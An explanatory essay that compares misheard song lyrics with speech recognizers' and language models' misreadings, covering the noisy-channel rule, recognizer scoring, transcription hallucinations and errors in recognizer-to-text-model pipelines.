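Models are probably easier to correct than listeners when the user states what they meant. The larger model in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study fixed most faults after feedback, while some listeners report hearing a mondegreen every time a song plays. These results aren't directly comparable, because a listener who sees the printed lyric can accept it at once and sing the right words even if the recording still sounds wrong. No experiment has compared how listeners and models respond to the same kind of correction.

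Models are hardest to correct when new details only imply that an earlier answer was wrong. Christianson and colleagues' readers had a similar problem when a single verb implied that their first reading was wrong. So people may not do much better than models, but nobody has tested them on Laban and Hayashi's conversations.

Starting again can help a model in a way that it can't help a listener. Laban and Hayashi advise users to put everything they have said into one message and send it in a new conversation, where the earlier wrong answer no longer influences the model. Morosini and colleagues warn that a restart also discards useful information and may lead to the same failure. The user should therefore also change the wording that caused the misreading, because the model keeps the expectations it learned in training.

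Replaying a song doesn't erase a mondegreen, and a listener may keep mishearing the lyric for years. But a listener who learns the real lyric can remember it the next time the song comes on. When a user corrects an AI assistant's misreading of a prompt, the correction doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless the assistant saves notes, so the assistant may misread the same words again.

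## What the absence of sound changes

Mondegreens are mishearings, but a chatbot given a typed prompt has nothing to hear. Anyone who explains a chatbot's misreadings by comparing them with "Lady Mondegreen" has to address this objection.

A listener can be unsure which sounds occurred and where each word begins. Donders Wonders' *What misheard song lyrics can tell us about how we understand speech* illustrates this by running words together as "itsmorelikethis". English speakers can find some of the boundaries because "ts" ends English words far more often than it begins them. A language model receives the exact text the user typed, including the spaces, so only the user's meaning can be uncertain.

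The model also lacks clues that sound can give. *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (2026) points out that a transcript leaves out intonation and information about the speaker. Someone who says "Write to Sam and Priya's manager" can pause after "Sam" to show that they mean two people, but the typed version doesn't show that pause.

### The same lyric as sound and as text

Poliak and colleagues counted differing sounds, ignoring spaces. By that count, "kiss the sky" and "kiss this guy" differ in two of their eight sounds: the vowel after "th", and the k or g. Both differences are easy to miss in a song. To use invented numbers, if the sound reaching the ear is twice as probable when the singer sang "sky" as when the singer sang "guy", a listener who thought "guy" three times as likely beforehand will still hear "guy".

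Turning "the sky" into "this guy" on a keyboard takes four changes. The typist has to replace the e of "the" with an i, add an s, and replace the s and k of "sky" with g and u. If each slip has a probability of one in 1,000 and they occur independently, someone who meant "kiss this guy" would type "kiss the sky" once in a trillion attempts, which is too rare for any realistic expectation to outweigh.

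Typed words also have different neighbors from spoken ones. "Though" and "tough" are one letter apart but sound quite different, and "guy" becomes "gut" if a finger lands one key to the left. "Right" and "write" sound identical but reach a model as different tokens. *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a similar contrast in how systems represent words. A text model may treat words as related even if they sound nothing alike, whereas speech systems tend to give similar representations to similar-sounding words.

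Sound can still affect a prompt through the person typing it. Someone who types "there" for "their" has confused two words that sound the same, and Japanese typing software makes such errors easy. In these cases, though, the confusion happens before the model receives the prompt.

### Which part of the rule depends on sound

The likelihood in the noisy-channel formula covers errors at two stages. People may produce words they did not intend, and those words may become distorted on the way to the comprehender:

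P(perceived | meant) = Σ P(perceived | produced) × P(produced | meant)

The sum runs over everything the person might have produced. With a song, both factors matter. With a typed prompt, the prior is unchanged, but the first factor is 1 for the characters the user typed and 0 for anything else, so only the second factor remains.

The absence of sound therefore removes one source of error, but the rule still applies. Poliak and colleagues present the account as a theory of speech, text and sign, and Gibson and colleagues' readers repaired the sentence about the candle although the print was clear. The objection rules out errors like Wright's, because a model has no reason to divide a typed line into different words, but a model could still read "GAM" as "GAN", since that error depends on a belief about what people mistype.

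### How a speech recognizer combines sound and expectation

The objection fails completely for systems that process audio. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, describe the three parts of a traditional speech recognizer. An acoustic model identifies speech sounds, a pronunciation model links them to spellings, and a language model estimates which words are likely to occur together. The program then looks for the word sequence with the best combined score. *Towards explainable reference-free speech intelligibility evaluation of people with pathological speech* (2026) uses a score of this kind, which usually takes the form:

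score(W) = log P(audio | W) + α log P(W) + β|W|

Here W is a candidate sequence and |W| is the number of words in it. α is the weight given to the language model, and β is a bonus for each word, which stops the program from favoring short sequences. If α is 1 and β is 0, the formula is the noisy-channel rule in logarithms. DragonDictate used a simple version of it.

In the invented example, the sound favors "sky" by two to one and expectation favors "guy" by three to one. A recognizer with α at 1 will write "guy", but one with α below about 0.63 will write "sky". The bonus makes no difference because both phrases have three words.

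Modern recognizers usually merge the three parts into a single neural network, which has no α to inspect, so researchers must infer the balance from the network's behavior. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) made 700 artificial recordings in which an unexpected word sounded like an expected one, such as "white lice" where the context suggested "white rice". OpenAI's recognizer Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases. Qwen2-Audio, which attaches a large language model to the part of Whisper that processes audio, did so in 251. The researchers designed the recordings to provoke this error, so the rates are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary speech.

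Expectation seems to act before Whisper starts choosing words. Glazer and colleagues could get Whisper to write the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases by disrupting the part that processes audio, using activity recorded from white noise. They tried many components, so some of these successes may be luck, but it is surprising that the disruption helped at all.

Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, silenced single words in real recordings and measured how much less probable the correct word became. For a word with K tokens, their measure is:

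contribution = (1/K) Σ log [p(token | full audio) / p(token | edited audio)]

In six current systems, silencing the audio of a correctly transcribed word cut that word's probability by half at most for between 33% and 49% of words. The systems still wrote the silenced word about 80% of the time for the fifth of target words that depended least on their audio, compared with about 1% for the fifth that depended on it most.

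The systems may not have been guessing from context alone, because the sounds on either side of a missing word can contain traces of it. The result still resembles Warren's experiment with the cough, except that Warren's listeners noticed a silent gap and a transcript doesn't show one. A recognizer can depend on context in this way and still be accurate. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average error rate of the six systems and one of the highest shares of words that barely depended on their own sound.

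### Wrong words that fit the sound

Harrington and colleagues examined every error that CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, made on clear recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each recording lasted about five minutes. The 1,341 errors affected about 10% of the text, and 59% of them replaced what the speaker said with something else. More than two thirds of these substitutions sounded at least partly like the original.

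Some of the speech recognition errors resemble mondegreens more than anything a text model does with a typed prompt. "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi in India, became "good monkey", and "You support Leicester" became "You sport less time". "Summer's" became "some of us", with word boundaries where the speaker had none. The recognizer has to find words in an uncertain signal, and it outputs real words that roughly match the sound.

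Unlike collections of mondegreens, the study also counts the dull errors. Of the substitutions that changed the meaning, 54.4% made no sense in context. If people's mishearings divide in a similar way, Pinker's examples show only the half that people find funny. Results from one recognizer can't establish that they do, and the researchers knew the real words when they judged what made sense.

Just over a quarter of substitutions sounded right and made sense but changed the meaning. Such errors are hard to catch even with the recording. Harrington and colleagues, who have extensive training in phonetics, missed several in their first rounds of checking. They suspect that reading the transcript influenced what they heard.

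Song should produce even more of these errors, because it is harder to recognize than speech. *VocalParse* (2026) reports that its system got between 3.8% and 8.2% of the words wrong on three collections of singing. *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026) reports that a version of Whisper adapted to Greek songs got 33.4% wrong when the singing was accompanied by instruments. The languages and recordings differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems.

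When transcribing lyrics, machines also make errors that few listeners would. In *CMI-Bench* (2025), Qwen-Audio sometimes kept repeating a word, such as "go", that the singer had sung only two or three times. Its error rate was 115.7%, which is possible because added words count as errors, and it fell to 50% without those cases. In the Greek study, 19.5% of the 200 errors the researchers inspected were invented or badly corrupted text. *BASS* (2026) reports that audio language models add the most words in intros and outros, where often nobody is singing.

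### Text where nobody spoke

A recording without speech contains no evidence for one sentence over another, so nothing in it can correct an expectation. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made this problem widely known. In spring 2023, the researchers used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. It invented text in 1.4% of the transcripts. After a speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, for instance, the transcript continued, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The researchers classified 38% of the faulty transcripts as harmful, including ones with invented violence or false medical details.

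Whisper was more likely to invent text when recordings had longer stretches without speech. By December 2023, after an update, it still did so on only 12 of the 187 problem recordings. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran the same 187 through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and they considered the problem specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favored the other services.

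Later work shows that the problem is more general. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people check the output of seven leading recognizers, three of them from Nvidia, on recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. These rates are far above normal because the researchers chose clips on which the recognizers' transcripts differed most. On average, ten phrases made up 55% of a recognizer's inventions, and "thank you" and "okay" were among the most common.

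Recognizers also write text for recordings that contain only noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which one version of Whisper did this for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognizers did it for 25% to 29% of a different set. *IdolSongsJp Corpus* (2025) reports that Whisper often produced "thank you for your watching" when transcribing Japanese pop songs. The phrase is common in online videos but presumably wasn't in the songs.

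Whisper's internal state may encode the absence of speech. Glazer and colleagues trained simple classifiers on that state, and some of them separated speech from other sounds perfectly, even though the researchers had concentrated on non-speech recordings that Whisper turned into coherent words. This is consistent with the view that models detect a problem and answer anyway, but the classifiers used the state at the end of the transcript, so they may have picked up on the stock phrase Whisper had just written instead of its failure to find speech.

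A mondegreen is a mishearing of real words, so an invented "thank you" doesn't fit the term well. It is more like the chess move that HEARSAY supposedly printed in response to a cough.

### When a prompt changes what a model transcribes

Audio language models accept written text along with a recording, so researchers can change what a model expects without changing the sound. *HearInContext* (2026) does this to test whether a model can use the preceding conversation to choose correctly between "flour" and "flower". The recording is the same in both cases, so expectation is the only sensible basis for the choice.

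In *When Helpful Context Leaks*, Züfle and Niehues (2026) show how the same ability can go wrong. They found 679 pairs of similar-sounding words and put one word in the prompt while the recording contained the other. In their example, the speaker says "Texas" and the model writes "Nexus", the name of a confidential project mentioned in the prompt. They trained two models to use background text. These models made no such substitutions when the prompt left out the misleading word, but they did when it was included, and more often when it appeared in a full sentence. The errors were much rarer when the prompt also contained the spoken word.

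Because only the prompt changed, this is unusually direct evidence that expectation can make a machine mishear. The human equivalent is watching a music video with misleading subtitles. Donders Wonders describes one in which Dutch subtitles help viewers hear Coldplay's English lyrics as Dutch.

Written text can also override a recording. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) gave models false descriptions of recordings they were about to hear, and Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy on questions about the recordings fell from 87.8% to 1.7%. But the prompt presented the descriptions as derived from the audio, which gave the models a reason to trust them. The error is therefore more like believing a false report than mishearing. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) nevertheless describes a preference for text over contradictory sound as a critical weakness of these models.

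### A clean transcript of the wrong words

In many voice assistants, a recognizer transcribes the request and a text model answers it. If the recognizer makes a mistake, the text model receives a clean sentence that the user never said. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Whisper transcribed the word "seizure" in a doctor's dictation as "see you soon".

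Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recognizer gives "see you soon" a 60% probability and "seizure" 40% from the sound alone, and that the rest of the medical note favors "seizure" by 50 to one. Combining the two gives odds of about 33 to one for "seizure". But the text model receives only "see you soon", with no sign that the choice was close. It could still detect a possible error from the context, but it would need information about which words sound alike, because the two phrases are spelled very differently.

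Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested how a model corrects transcripts with and without the recording. Given the recording, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed "see you soon" back to "seizure". Without it, the model left the phrase alone, but its instructions in that condition also ruled out the change.

Missing audio led to needless corrections too. When Gemini checked its own transcripts without the recording, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of those that were already correct, depending on the collection. With the recording, the figure was 1% to 3%. In one case, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Some of these errors were only spelling differences. The two conditions also used different instructions, but those without audio were stricter about leaving text alone. Another model, Voxtral, rarely changed anything and did not show the same pattern.

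Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, measured how transcription errors affect answers. They converted 1,500 written questions into artificial speech, added noise and transcribed the result with Whisper. They then gave four text models each transcript with a passage containing the answer. One question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about the "first dynasty". In the worst noise, the models scored only about two thirds as high as they had on the original questions. The stronger models lost roughly the same share of their scores as the weaker ones, which suggests that the transcripts had lost information the models needed.

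Jung and Choi also told the models that the question came from a speech recognizer and might contain errors. This made almost no difference to the two largest models and made the other two slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues' warning about typing errors didn't help either. A general warning doesn't specify which word is doubtful or what it sounded like.

Sending the recording straight to the answering model might avoid the problem. In Jung and Choi's comparison, an audio model scored 0.850 out of 1 in quiet conditions, while a similar text model working from transcripts scored 0.813. Transcription errors don't explain most of that gap, because the text model scored only 0.819 when it had the original typed questions. But in the worst noise the gap grew from 0.037 to 0.112, so direct access to the sound probably helped.

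Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion about noise. Billa found that current speech models behave in most uses like a recognizer attached to a text model, but that noise reduces their performance more than it reduces the performance of that combination. The literal transcript even appears in their internal states. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) describes cases where this internal transcript was wrong but sounded similar to the input. Such a model can lose information about how ambiguous the sound was without producing a written transcript. Jung and Choi tested only one audio model, on artificial Korean speech, so their result may not apply to others.

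*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples in which a speech model identified what the user wanted even though a separate recognizer had badly mistranscribed the request. In another example, the speech model identified the general request but replaced "rap" with "rock", while a text model working from a correct transcript got the word right. Those words are closer in meaning than in sound, so the error looks more like a text model's than a mishearing.

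Developers can keep the two steps and preserve some of the uncertainty by passing on several candidate transcripts instead of one. Kudryavtsev and colleagues cite earlier correction systems that trained on such lists and improved accuracy. If "seizure" is second on the list, the text model doesn't need to infer what "see you soon" might have sounded like.
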